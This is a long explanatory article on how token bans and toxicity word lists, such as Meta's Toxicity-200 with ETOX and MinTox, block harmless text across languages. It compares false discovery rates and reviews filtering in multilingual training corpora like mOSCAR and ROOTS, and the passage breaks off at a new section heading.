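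The smallest pieces are bytes, the units in which computers store text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, while most Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Thai characters take three. If a tokenizer has no token for a character, it represents it with tokens for single bytes or pairs of bytes. *Language model tokenizers introduce unfairness between languages* reports that GPT-2's tokenizer needs three tokens for 言, the common Japanese character for "say". GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k_base, needs three tokens for more than 65% of *kanji*, the Chinese characters used in Japanese.

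Banning one of these fragments can block much more than the targeted word. The character 屎 ("shit") has the bytes E5 B1 8E in hexadecimal, and 山 ("mountain") has E5 B1 B1, so a ban on the fragment E5 B1 can block both.

| What the ban blocks | Characters that begin this way | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 4,096 | 山 ("mountain"), 学 ("study") |
| E5 B1 | 64 | 山 ("mountain"), 屋 ("house") |
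| 8E, but only after E5 B1 | 1 | None |

The first two bans would stop a model from writing any of those characters that its tokenizer encodes as bytes. A ban on the byte E0 would do even more harm, because almost all letters of the Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Thai scripts begin with that byte.

Some real software bans bytes. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, suppresses symbols that nobody says aloud, such as musical notes. If a note takes several tokens, the program suppresses only the first. A comment in a copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, describes this as safe because the notes share their first two bytes only with other miscellaneous symbols. These include ♥ and the chess pieces, which a transcript can do without. Checking which other characters share the bytes is a sensible precaution for any byte ban.

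The same code suppresses Japanese quotation brackets and the straight double quotation mark. A settings file for Whisper on Hugging Face also suppressed the apostrophe and the hyphen, until a correction titled *Allow single quotes "'" and hyphens "-"* removed them from the list. French needs the apostrophe in phrases as basic as *l'eau* ("the water"). The correction does not record how many transcripts the error affected.

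### What bans cost in English

Researchers have used word bans on language models for years. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues (2020) tried several ways to make GPT-2's output less toxic, including setting the probability of listed swearwords and slurs to zero.

Later work shows the tradeoff more clearly. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) added a word filter to another detoxifying method and found that maximum toxicity fell from 0.426 to 0.178. In one setting, perplexity rose from 7.195 to 19.657. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, and a large rise often means less coherent writing. Some rise is inevitable, though, because a ban forces the model to use less probable words, even when they are good substitutes.

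Paech and colleagues provide better evidence of collateral damage, because they applied the same list in two ways. The list contained overused phrases from English fiction, such as "voice barely above a whisper", rather than insults. One method banned tokens outright. The other, the Antislop Sampler, acts only after a complete phrase appears. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again.

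Token banning with an 8,000-entry list cut the writing quality of Google's Gemma 3 12B from 68 to 28 out of 100, as judged by GPT-5 on 1,000 outputs. The text became repetitive and incoherent, with spelling mistakes. The sampler removed every listed phrase and left quality slightly above the original level, so most of the damage must have come from blocking tokens that also appear in other words. Most toxicity lists are much shorter than 8,000 entries, but Paech and colleagues considered token banning unusable even at 2,000. The sampler, however, cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 entries and by 96% with 8,000.

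The sampler can also apply a soft ban, which multiplies the probability of a phrase's first token by 10^(−10*s*), where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1. In one example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model gives *Tapestry* a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, *Mural*, 0.0005. With *s* = 0.2, *Tapestry* falls to 0.0099 but is still about 20 times as likely as *Mural*, so the model can write about the subject.

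In the Swedish sentence, the same soft ban would cut *slut* from 0.70 to 0.007, far below the 0.20 for *början*. A soft ban still lets the model write a word that has no likely alternative, but when a wrong word is also plausible, the ban can lead the model to write that word instead. Paech and colleagues warn that their method might suppress legitimate dialects or minority styles, but they did not test for this.

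### MinTox and banned words in translation

The fullest test of a ban meant for safety across many languages comes from Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*. Their system, MinTox, targets translations that contain an insult when the original has none. It works as follows:

1. The model translates the sentence normally.
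2. ETOX checks the translation against the Toxicity-200 list for that language. If it finds nothing, the translation stands.
3. If ETOX finds a toxic word, it also checks the original. If the original contains one too, the translation stands.
4. Otherwise the program splits the detected word into tokens, including versions with different capitalisation, and translates again with those token sequences banned.

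The second translation uses beam search, which keeps and extends the five most promising partial translations at each step. MinTox drops any that produce the banned word. Most sentences are not translated a second time, so the ban cannot harm them.

The results below come from two Meta translation models. Each is an average over the language pairs in which the model had added toxic words. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation.

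| Task | Sentences flagged before | Sentences flagged after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text, from English | 0.592% | 0.033% | 17.96 | 17.29 |
| Speech to text, into English | 0.223% | 0.014% | 17.06 | 17.06 |
| Speech to text, from English | 0.488% | 0.082% | 22.31 | 22.28 |
| Speech to speech, from English | 0.356% | 0.268% | 18.69 | 18.69 |

Detected toxicity fell by 94% for written translation but only 25% for speech translation from English. One reason is that the ban controls only the text stage of speech translation. The model then turns that text into speech, which the researchers had to transcribe before checking it for toxicity.

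The stable BLEU scores are weaker evidence that MinTox is harmless than they look. MinTox changes fewer than one sentence in a hundred, so even serious damage to those sentences would hardly move the average. The drop of 0.67 for text translation is therefore surprisingly large. A few second attempts may have caused it by producing very long or repetitive output, but the paper does not explain the drop.

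ETOX also both triggers the ban and measures its success. A translation passes if it avoids the listed words, even if the new version is wrong or still insulting. The examples that Costa-jussà and colleagues publish include both:

| English original | First translation | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| a plump father | Catalan: "a stupid father" | "a robust father" |
| swole (very muscular) women | Catalan: women with a vulgar adjective | "women" |
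| a redneck mother | Spanish: "a silly mother" | "a dishonest mother" |
| not a mute girl | Russian: "not a dumb girl", in the sense of stupid | "not a deaf girl" |
| a hunky grandma | Catalan: "an idiot grandma" | "a donkey grandma", which is still an insult |

In several of these cases, the first translation was already wrong, and the ban only made the model use its next guess. In another Russian example, the model kept the insult but changed its grammatical ending, producing a form that was not on the list.

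The model could write a banned word again by splitting it into different tokens. After the ban, native speakers confirmed that 21 Catalan translations were toxic, and 18 of them contained *porqueria*. In 17 cases, the word had also been in the first translation. MinTox had banned *por* + *quer* + *ia*, but the model wrote *por* + *qu* + *eria*. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest banning every possible split of a word. This would prevent such repeats but could also block additional harmless words that share those pieces.

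They also tried banning the whole list during the second search. In speech-to-text translation from English, this reduced the share of flagged sentences from 0.176% to 0.080%, but BLEU fell from 24.92 to 23.89. Into English, flagged sentences fell from 0.314% to zero and BLEU from 22.58 to 22.09. They kept the single-word ban because banning the whole list took more computing time for a modest gain. Banning more words seems to lower translation quality, but the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from blocking harmless uses of listed words.

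A native Spanish speaker reviewed 856 translations that the system had flagged and judged 30 of them harmless, a false discovery rate of 3.5%. The harmless words that triggered flags included *vegas*, which means "fertile plains" but also appears in Las Vegas, *perico* ("parakeet") and *maciza* ("solid"). In Catalan, the reviewer found one harmless case among 232. These rates do not apply to ordinary text, because the English test sentences described people with words such as "stocky" and "redneck", which the model often mistranslated as insults.

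All these mistakes occurred within one language, because MinTox applies the list for the language it is translating into. The speech tests also left out Igbo, Burmese, Nepali and Assamese because ETOX flagged too much in them, and a ban may do the most harm in those languages. Costa-jussà and colleagues add that in languages without spaces between words, where ETOX searches for tokens, it could find a toxic word inside a harmless one, like *ass* in *assigned*, if the tokenizer splits the word there.

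### Suppressing tokens to control the output language

Some developers suppress tokens to stop a model from slipping into the wrong language. The method is similar to banning tokens for safety, but the tests are often more informative because they include tasks the model should still do well.

Multilingual models sometimes insert a Chinese word into a Korean answer. To prevent this, *Smoothie-Qwen* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lowers the scores of Chinese tokens in Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. It selects every token with characters in the Unicode range U+4E00 to U+9FFF, a total of 26,153 tokens, or 17% of the vocabulary. But Unicode gives Chinese and Japanese the same code for most of the characters they share, so the range also includes the Japanese characters for "mountain", "school" and "Japan".

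The program also finds 1,457 byte fragments that might form Chinese characters. It estimates the risk *r* of each by joining it to random tokens. If 12 of 100 combinations produce a Chinese character, the risk is 0.12. Complete Chinese characters have a risk of 1. The program then multiplies each token's score by

*S* = 1 − (1 − *m*) × log(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / log *k*

where *m* is the smallest factor allowed and *k* sets how strongly the method treats low-risk fragments. With the recommended values, *m* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, a complete Chinese character keeps half its score and a fragment with a risk of 0.12 keeps about 84%. Fragments that mostly serve other scripts therefore suffer less than they would under a ban, though Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can penalise harmless ones.

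The headline result, a rise in the suppression rate for Chinese from 19% to 95%, comes from 1,000 prompts that asked in Korean for the Chinese translation of a word, so Chinese was the correct answer. In ordinary answers to Korean exam questions, the original model already scored 99% or more for avoiding Chinese. Accuracy on two Korean exams hardly changed, moving from 71.5% to 71.0% and from 38.5% to 39.5%. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that Korean exam performance survived, but it also shows that the method blocks legitimate requests. When a user asked for the numbers one to three in Chinese, the altered model gave the pronunciation but left out the characters.

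A method that takes context into account avoids some of this. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict at each step which kinds of token are acceptable. The gate sorts tokens into four families: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and everything else. It never blocks the last two, and it always allows the family of the most recent token that was not a symbol. Because Chinese and Japanese share a family, the gate does not suppress Japanese to stop Chinese, but it also cannot stop a model from confusing the two. Nor can it stop a model from confusing Spanish with English, which both use Latin script.

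Among Qwen3-8B translations that should have contained no Latin letters, the gate cut the share that did from 12.1% to 2.0%, and BLEU stayed at 12.1. One reason this works is that when the model was about to switch language by mistake, a token in the right language was among its top three choices 99% of the time. A safety ban on a harmless word doesn't guarantee a good replacement, because the next choice may be in the right language but have the wrong meaning.

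The researchers also measured harm to legitimate mixing, such as an English product name in an Arabic sentence. The gate allowed 86.7% of the English insertions that human reviewers had judged natural and blocked the rest, about one in eight. On sentences whose human translations sometimes included Latin letters, the gate reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with such letters from 46.3% to 25.9%. That is about a third lower than the human share of 38.4%, though Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe it as not much lower. They add that it is still above Claude Sonnet 4's 23.3%, and that neither comparison gives a correct amount of mixing.

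In *CHERRY*, Kwon and Park (2026) let each request to their small Korean model specify which scripts the model may use. They sort the vocabulary into 13 groups by script and ban tokens outside the permitted groups, except for protected ones such as digits, code and mixed fragments. Their test was very small. The model wrote no Chinese characters even without the ban, so the Chinese prompts did not test it. When the researchers allowed only Latin script on a Korean prompt, Korean characters fell from 46 to 9. The model assembled those nine from protected byte fragments. Banning the fragments would have removed them, but could also have blocked characters in permitted scripts.

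Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Matters*, took a reasoning model based on Llama 3 and blocked every token except those used for one language, which left 4,225 tokens for Chinese and 1,410 for Japanese. They compared this with prefilling, which bans nothing but starts the model's reasoning with a phrase in the desired language. On mathematics problems in Japanese, the model solved 42.0% with the restricted vocabulary and 32.6% with prefilling. In Chinese it solved 73.6% either way. Both methods push the model towards a particular language, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of blocking tokens on accuracy. With only Japanese tokens available, 18.4% of the reasoning on Japanese problems still came out in Chinese, presumably because the two languages share so many characters.

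The four studies differ widely in whether they measured harm to legitimate text:

| Study | Languages tested | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Korean, with a few English prompts | Accuracy in Korean and failed requests for Chinese, but nothing in Japanese |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | Mainly Arabic, Hebrew, Korean, Thai, Greek, Russian and Vietnamese | Task performance and lost Latin-script words, but nothing in Japanese |
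| Kwon and Park | Korean, with a few Chinese and Python prompts | Only whether Python code survived |
| Tam and colleagues | English, Chinese and Japanese | Accuracy in mathematics, but not harm to other languages |

Ji and colleagues suggest also using their method against profanity and slurs. The method changes the model once, before anyone uses it, so it cannot adjust to the language of a request. If it lowered the score of *slut* to prevent an English insult, it would lower the score of the Swedish word *slut* ("end") by the same amount wherever the two share a token.

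## How often are toxicity lists wrong outside English?

Native speakers have checked matches from Meta's Toxicity-200 lists in several languages, and the share they rejected as wrong varied widely. In one test they rejected none of 1,827 Spanish matches but 29 of 49 in Simplified Chinese. On more varied, encyclopaedic sentences, they rejected 32 of 37 matches across eight languages. The share of wrong matches depends on the text as well as the list, so a list's quality can't be summarised in a single figure.

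### How Meta built and first tested the lists

When Meta built Toxicity-200, trained classifiers existed only for English and a few other languages, so Meta asked professional translators to translate and extend an English list. That list covered profanity, insults, pornographic terms, hate speech, bullying terms and parts of the body associated with sex. A second translator could review the result. Fewer translators were available for small languages, so one person's judgement could shape a whole list.

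The median list has 143 entries, but the average is 271 because the lists for languages with many word endings, such as Czech and Polish, have more than 2,000 each. The shortest list has 36 entries and the longest has 6,078.

ETOX matches these entries as whole words or phrases. It lowercases all text first, so it cannot distinguish a name from an ordinary word with the same spelling.

Meta first tested the lists on Jigsaw, a set of English comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. About 14% of the comments in the test were toxic. Meta machine-translated the test comments into the other languages and compared each list's matches with the labels on the English originals.

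| | English | French | Average of the other languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments caught | 71.4% | 63.6% | 22.8% |
| Harmless comments flagged (false-alarm rate) | 6.6% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| Flagged comments that were harmless (false discovery rate) | 37% | 40% | 44% |

The last column covers only languages that Meta's system translated reasonably well. The average list flagged fewer harmless comments than the English one, but it also caught less than a third as many toxic ones. If only 1% of the comments had been toxic, about nine in ten flagged comments would have been harmless at the same rates, both in English and in the average other language.

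Machine translation makes these results hard to interpret. It may have softened an insult so that the list no longer matched it, or added an insult to a harmless comment. Checking the matches themselves avoids this problem.

### What native speakers found

Costa-jussà and colleagues used HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences made by inserting descriptions of people into templates, such as "I am a disabled parent." They translated the sentences into 164 languages and ran ETOX on the translations. For eight of the languages, a native-speaking linguist read every translation that ETOX flagged.

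The linguists accepted a match if the entry was toxic in every context or toxic in that sentence. They rejected a match if the entry was ambiguous and had its harmless meaning in the sentence. The instructions gave the example of *prick* in a sentence about feeling "a small prick".

| Language | Matches | Harmless matches | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 49 | 29 | 59.2% |
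| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 35.8% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 5.9% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 0.9% |
| French | 898 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 0% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The paper calls the last column the false positive rate, but it divides by the number of flagged translations, so these are false discovery rates. The actual false positive rates are far lower. The 427 Persian errors, for example, are about 0.09% of all Persian translations.

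The paper also says that five languages have rates below 1%, but only Basque, French, Catalan and Spanish do. The fifth is apparently Traditional Chinese, where ETOX found no matches, so there is no rate to calculate. The list still missed some toxic text. In a sample of 280 unflagged translations, the linguist found two that contained toxic variants of listed words.

Even the zero for Catalan is somewhat uncertain. If nearly 2% of Catalan matches were harmless, a random sample of 158 matches would still include no harmless ones about one time in twenty.

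The matches are also far from independent, because each description appears in about 780 sentences. Translations of the word *queer* alone produced 218 toxic mistranslations in French and 374 in Kinyarwanda. A few ambiguous entries could have caused most of the 427 Persian errors. Similarly, a model that repeatedly mistranslates one description as a real insult can make a list look very accurate.

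### Why the lists did worse on FLORES-200

Costa-jussà and colleagues repeated the check with the same translation model, languages and lists on FLORES-200, a translation benchmark with sentences from Wikimedia sites. This time, 32 of the 37 matches were harmless. These included 19 of the 23 matches in Kinyarwanda, all nine in Persian, both in Basque and the only one in Catalan. Simplified Chinese had one harmless match and one toxic one, and the other three languages had no matches.

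Part of the reason is that toxic translations were rarer, which raises the false discovery rate even if a list makes no more mistakes per sentence. HolisticBias contains many unusual descriptions of people, which the model often mistranslated as insults. FLORES-200 contains few such traps. But the totals for the eight languages suggest that there was also a second reason:

| | HolisticBias | FLORES-200 |
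|---|---|---|
| Translations | about 3.8 million | 8,096 |
| Toxic matches | 13,375 (0.35%) | 5 (0.06%) |
| Harmless matches | 815 (0.02%) | 32 (0.40%) |
| False discovery rate | 5.7% | 86% |

Toxic matches were about six times rarer in FLORES-200 than in HolisticBias, but harmless matches were about 18 times more common. The difference in toxicity therefore explains only part of the result, and vocabulary probably explains the rest. HolisticBias combines 26 templates with about 600 descriptions and 30 nouns, so its translations use a narrow range of words, and most ambiguous entries can't match any of them. FLORES-200 covers many more subjects. These ratios are rough, since there were only five toxic matches and more than half of the harmless ones were in Kinyarwanda.

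FLORES-200 is probably the better guide for filtering web pages, because web pages also use a wide vocabulary and most sentences on them are harmless. HolisticBias is better for testing whether a translation model adds insults, which was the purpose of the study.

Meta also ran the detector on a larger model's FLORES-200 translations between English and 201 languages, in both directions. The detector flagged 0.80% of translations from English but 0.27% of translations into English, although the English originals contained three toxic items in 1,012 sentences. Meta left open whether the lists for other languages flagged too much or the model added more insults in those languages. The native speakers' results suggest that many of the extra matches were false.

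### The same pattern in SeamlessM4T

Meta's staff later checked the matches in translations by SeamlessM4T. On HolisticBias, 97 to 98% of the matches were truly toxic. On FLEURS, a set of recorded sentences based on an earlier version of FLORES-200, 80 to 84% of the matches in translations from English were false.

They checked a comparison system in the same way. It used Whisper, with a separate Meta translation model for translations out of English.

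| False discovery rate on FLEURS, speech to text | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | 83.7% | 57.7% |
| Comparison system | 81.4% | 19.7% |

The two figures in the last column come from the same English list and the same recordings. The list had a much higher false discovery rate on translations from SeamlessM4T, the better model, mainly because Whisper added many more real insults. For every 100 matches in SeamlessM4T's output, about 58 were harmless and 42 toxic, while Whisper's output had about 200 matches, of which about 39 were harmless and 161 toxic.

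False discovery rates can be high in English too. The English list needed no translation, yet more than half of its flags on SeamlessM4T's output were wrong.

### Real speech in 30 languages

Translations are an unusual kind of text, so tests on real speech are a useful check. For *MuTox* (2024), Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues collected short recordings in 30 languages, with 20,000 each for English and Spanish and about 4,000 for each of the others. Annotators with native-level skills listened to each recording and judged whether it was toxic. For the test, Whisper transcribed the speech and ETOX searched the transcripts.

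Across the 30 languages, ETOX had an average precision of 0.17, so about 83% of the recordings it flagged were harmless. The table shows some of these languages.

| Language | Toxic recordings in the test | Toxic recordings caught | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 362 of 1,486 | 36% | 57% |
| Spanish | 585 of 2,941 | 33% | 59% |
| English | 486 of 2,918 | 31% | 60% |
| French | 124 of 1,477 | 39% | 90% |
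| Persian | 81 of 1,487 | 68% | 93% |
| Hindi | 166 of 1,399 | 1% | 94% |
| Hebrew | 60 of 1,450 | 53% | 96% |
| Mandarin | 140 of 1,487 | 0% | No correct matches |
| Urdu | 278 of 1,486 | 0% | No correct matches |

The paper reports a precision of 0.00 for ETOX in Mandarin and Urdu. ETOX may have flagged only harmless recordings, or it may have flagged nothing, since programs often report zero in both cases. Either way, it missed all 278 toxic Urdu recordings.

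In a similar test, *Seamless* (2023) reports that ETOX had a precision of 0.00 and a recall of 0.02 for Korean. It caught about 2% of the toxic recordings, and more than 99% of the recordings it flagged were harmless. For Bengali, the precision was 0.01.

The Spanish list made no errors on HolisticBias but had a false discovery rate of 59% on real speech, partly because the two studies counted errors differently. The linguists who read translations accepted any entry that is always toxic. The speech annotators judged the whole recording, and their instructions told them not to count mild slang or complaints about things, such as "school sucks!" These annotators could consult the Toxicity-200 lists while deciding which words were toxic, so the lists might have done worse with annotators who had never seen them.

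Speech recognition also adds errors. In tests of SeamlessM4T's Catalan speech, the transcripts usually spelled *merda* ("shit") as *mereda*, which ETOX could not match. Such errors mostly make a list miss toxic speech, but a wrongly transcribed word could also match an entry by accident.

For the 28 languages other than English and Spanish, the researchers chose many of the recordings because ETOX had flagged the text, and in part of the selection they capped each listed word at 200 sentences. This made the sample varied but gave rare entries more weight than they would have in ordinary speech, so the false discovery rates cannot be applied directly to podcasts or phone calls in those languages.

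### Which words cause the errors

The MuTox paper also calculates precision for each word that ETOX found in English and Spanish. These per-word figures are more useful for repairing a list than an overall rate, because they show which entries to remove or replace.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Different words found | 110 | 187 |
| Words with a precision above 0.4 | 59 | 110 |
| Among the worst | *stupid*, *fool* | *tonto* ("silly"), *maldito* ("damned") |
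| Among the best | forms of *fuck* and *shit* | forms of *joder* ("fuck") |

For the other 51 English and 77 Spanish words, at least 60% of the matches were harmless. A word above the threshold could also match harmless text more often than toxic text, since at a precision of 0.41, 59% of matches are false.

The least precise English words were also among the most frequent, so they lowered the precision of the whole list. Forms of *fuck* and *shit* had a precision above 0.8 and found a good share of the toxic recordings. Slurs were usually correct matches but found few of the toxic recordings. Removing a handful of mild insults from the list would therefore probably avoid many errors, but the list would then miss some real abuse that uses those words.

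Unlike *prick*, *stupid* has much the same meaning in most sentences, but people disagree about whether it is offensive enough to count as toxic.

Costa-jussà and colleagues found some false matches in other translations when they tested MinTox. The Spanish reviewer considered eight of the matched forms harmless in any context, including *homo*, *rule* and *chanta*. *Cachondo* and *carajo* were toxic in some contexts but not in the ones the reviewer saw. In Catalan, the only harmless match was *Pet*, which the detector matched to the Catalan noun *pet* ("fart").

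*Rule* and *Pet* look like English words or names that the model copied into its translation. If so, they are cross-language collisions, but they are exceptions. ETOX uses each language's own list, so a collision can occur only when a foreign word or name appears in the text.

Meta attributed most false matches to entries that are toxic only in some contexts and to mistakes in splitting text into words. Both problems can occur within one language. None of these tests involved running an English list over harmless text in another language, so their high error rates do not show how often English lists match ordinary words in Swedish or Turkish.

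### The languages that are missing

The averages in these studies leave out many of the languages where the lists work worst. Costa-jussà and colleagues removed 36 of the 200 languages before analysing HolisticBias, and the speech evaluations of SeamlessM4T and MinTox left out four.

| Evaluation | Languages left out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias translations | Assamese, Awadhi, Bengali, Bhojpuri, Burmese, Chhattisgarhi, Eastern Panjabi, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Kashmiri, Khmer, Lao, Magahi, Maithili, Malayalam, Marathi, Meitei, Nepali, Odia, Sanskrit, Santali, Shan, Sinhala, Tamil, Telugu, Thai | The program could not reliably separate the words |
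| HolisticBias translations | Hungarian, Japanese, Korean, Standard Tibetan, Tamasheq in two scripts, Yue Chinese | Unknown characters, untranslated English or similar problems prevented matching words in the translation to the original |
| HolisticBias translations | Igbo, Pangasinan | Too many entries were toxic only in some contexts |
| SeamlessM4T and MinTox speech tests | Assamese, Burmese, Igbo, Nepali | ETOX flagged too much because of faulty word splitting and inconsistent lists |

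Costa-jussà and colleagues left out the seven languages in the second row because they could not reliably trace each toxic word in those languages back to the English word that had caused it. The study therefore does not show whether the word lists for those languages are good or bad.

The other exclusions are more worrying for anyone who wants to use the lists as filters. All four languages missing from the speech tests were already missing from the HolisticBias study, so there were reasons to distrust the results for the same languages in two separate sets of translations. The affected languages include Hindi and Bengali, which hundreds of millions of people speak.

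Costa-jussà and colleagues also removed any language in which ETOX flagged more than 5% of the translations, reasoning that its list must be malformed. This makes sense for comparing translation quality, since a broken list would make a good translation look toxic. But the cutoff also limits the reported range to 0 to 5%, which excludes the worst lists.

Leaving out languages can change an average a lot. ETOX flagged an average of 0.36% of the translations in the remaining languages. If it had flagged 5% in each of the 36 missing languages, the average for all 200 would have been about 1.2%. The actual figure could be higher or lower, because some of the missing languages have lists that match almost nothing.

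The speech results for Hindi and Bengali suggest that this second problem is common. ETOX caught 1% of the toxic Hindi recordings in the MuTox test and none of the Bengali ones. Hindi, Kannada, Maithili, Telugu and Magahi were among the lowest-scoring languages in Meta's earlier test on translated comments, which Meta attributed partly to poor word splitting. A filter using these lists could remove harmless Hindi text and still miss almost all the toxic text.

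The native speakers' check covered none of the 36 languages. Four of the eight languages it did cover, Spanish, French, Catalan and Basque, are western European, and they had the four lowest measured rates. Kinyarwanda was the only African language checked. The low rates for the European languages are therefore weak evidence about the lists for Igbo or Burmese.

A method Meta used to compare the toxicity of training data across languages could help find bad lists without a native speaker for every language. Meta counted each list's matches in translations of the Christian Bible and subtracted them as a baseline. The Bible has much the same content in every language, so if one list produces far more matches than the others, the likely cause is the list or the way the program splits words. This method would miss some errors because many modern words do not appear in the Bible, but it would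 show which lists to check first.

### Newer lists and tests

Newer word lists still vary greatly in length between languages. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes a toxic lexicon for 15 languages with 140,517 entries for Russian and 15,629 for Tatar, but only 328 for Japanese, 247 for German, 245 for Amharic and 133 for Hindi.

These lengths don't show how often the lists are wrong, since a long list may contain the same few words with many different endings, and a short one may contain only words that are nearly always abusive. But the differences in length make it risky to compare how much toxic text the lists find in different languages. A filter could flag more Russian than Hindi because it has more Russian entries to match. A list can also have no false positives because it finds nothing, as happened when Sabadin and colleagues tested a Hindi lexicon on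 Hindi written in Latin letters.

Evaluations of newer translation systems still leave out some of the languages with the least data. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, reports a study in which people rated translations from two systems. In several language pairs, more than 80% of the first ratings were the lowest possible, so the researchers cancelled the rest and left those pairs out of that round. The study measured translation quality rather than toxicity, but its average likewise excludes the languages in which the systems failed most completely.

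## What have word lists removed from multilingual training data?

Developers who filter training data usually publish how much text they removed, but rarely how much of it was harmless. A word list that removes 1% of Spanish pages may be removing pornography, or recipes for monkfish, which is called "rape" in Spanish.

C4's method spread to other languages. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) reports that multilingual C4 used a simple bad-word filter, and links to the "Dirty, Naughty" list. Other projects have narrowed their lists, searched web addresses instead of text, or labelled suspect pages without removing them.

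### An English pattern for 163 languages

*mOSCAR* documents an unusually clear case of developers applying an English filter to text in other languages. They collected pages with text and images from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and kept about 303 million documents in 163 languages. Two of their filters screened text by its vocabulary.

The first filter was an English regular expression, a search pattern that can match several related strings at once, meant to detect adult content. The developers ran it on pages in every language and removed the whole page if any text segment, such as a heading or paragraph, matched. This removed 0.5% of documents on average, most of them English.

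The developers thought it very likely that they were also discarding safe pages. They deliberately favoured recall (the share of harmful pages that a filter catches) over precision (the share of removed pages that are harmful). Their example of a likely mistake was removing text from communities that use explicit words in a non-sexual way. An English pattern can cause this kind of error, and it can also match unrelated words in other languages.

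The figures put a rough limit on how many collisions there were. English makes up about 17% of the finished corpus. If its share was similar before filtering, and just over half of the removed pages were English, then the pattern removed about 1.5% of English pages and 0.3% of all others. The 0.3% would be lower if English pages made up more of the removals. It also includes pages that really were pornographic, so the share of harmless pages removed in other languages must have been even smaller. For Latin-script languages alone, the limit would be somewhat higher, because Russian or Japanese pages seldom contain English strings.

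An average like this can hide serious damage to a small language. The finished corpus has only 785 documents in Tok Pisin, which is based on English. If the pattern had removed a tenth of the Tok Pisin pages, the loss would have been fewer than 100 documents, too few to noticeably change an average over hundreds of millions. Eight other languages have fewer than 1,000 documents, and Twi, a language of Ghana, has 286.

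The second filter removed pages with two different Toxicity-200 entries. The developers report removal rates of 0.95%, 2.13%, 0.47% and 0.64% for languages grouped by size. The differences could reflect how much toxic text the pages contained, but lists of different lengths and poor word splitting could produce the same pattern.

The developers also checked documents flagged by this filter by hand and found 568 toxic ones. Their wording doesn't make clear whether they checked 1,000 or 2,000, so either 43% or 72% of the flagged documents in the sample were not toxic. Even 43% is high for a rule that requires two different entries in order to avoid mistakes.

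If the same rates held in a language with a million pages and a removal rate of 2.13%, the filter would remove 21,300 pages, of which 9,200 to 15,300 would be harmless. The sample is too small to give a rate for each language, since even 2,000 documents spread evenly over 163 languages would be only about 12 per language. Most of these mistakes were probably not collisions, because the filter used lists made for the languages it was checking.

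### Lists cut down by native speakers

The developers of ROOTS relied much more on people who spoke the languages. They built the corpus, which covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, to train BLOOM, an open multilingual language model. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 62% of the text came from sources that volunteers had chosen and documented. The other 38% came from a web crawl, which needed more filtering. The project used the crawl only for the 13 languages in which native speakers could set the filters.

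For each of these languages, the project gathered existing lists of flagged words and asked native speakers to shorten them. The instructions were strict:

- Keep only words that are associated with pornography and always have a sexual meaning.
- Remove words with medical, scientific, colloquial or everyday uses.
- Remove all insults.
- Remove all words that refer to race or sexual orientation.

A speaker who followed these rules would take *breast* and *queer* off the English list and *kafir* off the Indonesian one. The resulting filter does not remove insults or hate speech. Its purpose was to remove pornographic spam, and a project with a wider aim would need another method for insults and hate speech.

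The filter removed a page if too large a share of its words were on the list, so a single flagged word was not enough. Native speakers chose the cutoff for their language with a tool that showed how different settings would affect real documents. The project did not publish a count of the harmless pages it removed.

Counting words was difficult in some languages. For Chinese, the project used a program to split the text into words. Vietnamese puts a space between syllables, and a word can have two or three of them, so the filter counted every single syllable and every run of two or three neighbouring syllables. This let it find longer entries, but it could also match two syllables that belong to different words, as happens with the Chinese characters in "traffic at the junction". The extra runs also roughly tripled the total "word" count, so a Vietnamese cutoff is not comparable with an English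 one.

The flagged-word filter removed about 1% of the documents in each language. Laurençon and colleagues also publish removal rates for each language, but these combine all their filters, including those for repetition, odd characters, very short pages and text that did not resemble natural language.

| Language | Documents removed by all filters |
|---|---|
| Bengali | 48.8% |
| Hindi | 25.7% |
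| Chinese | 23.1% |
| Vietnamese | 21.3% |
| Catalan | 21.1% |
| Arabic | 20.3% |
| English | 17.2% |
| French | 17.0% |
| Spanish | 16.9% |
| Urdu | 15.8% |
| Portuguese | 12.6% |
| Indonesian | 10.4% |
| Basque | 5.2% |

Flagged words removed only about 1% of documents, so nearly all of the Bengali loss must have come from the other filters.

The flagged-word rule was also lenient. Laurençon and colleagues found that the filtered web pages still tended to have a higher share of flagged words than the sources that volunteers had chosen. This fits their instruction to favour precision, the opposite of the choice in *mOSCAR*.

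In ROOTS, all 13 languages taken from the web crawl had their own filter settings. A copy of the code on Hugging Face uses default settings for any language that has none, so anyone who reused it on a new language without adding settings would be relying on cutoffs that no speaker of that language had chosen.

### A Japanese list that blocked whole sites

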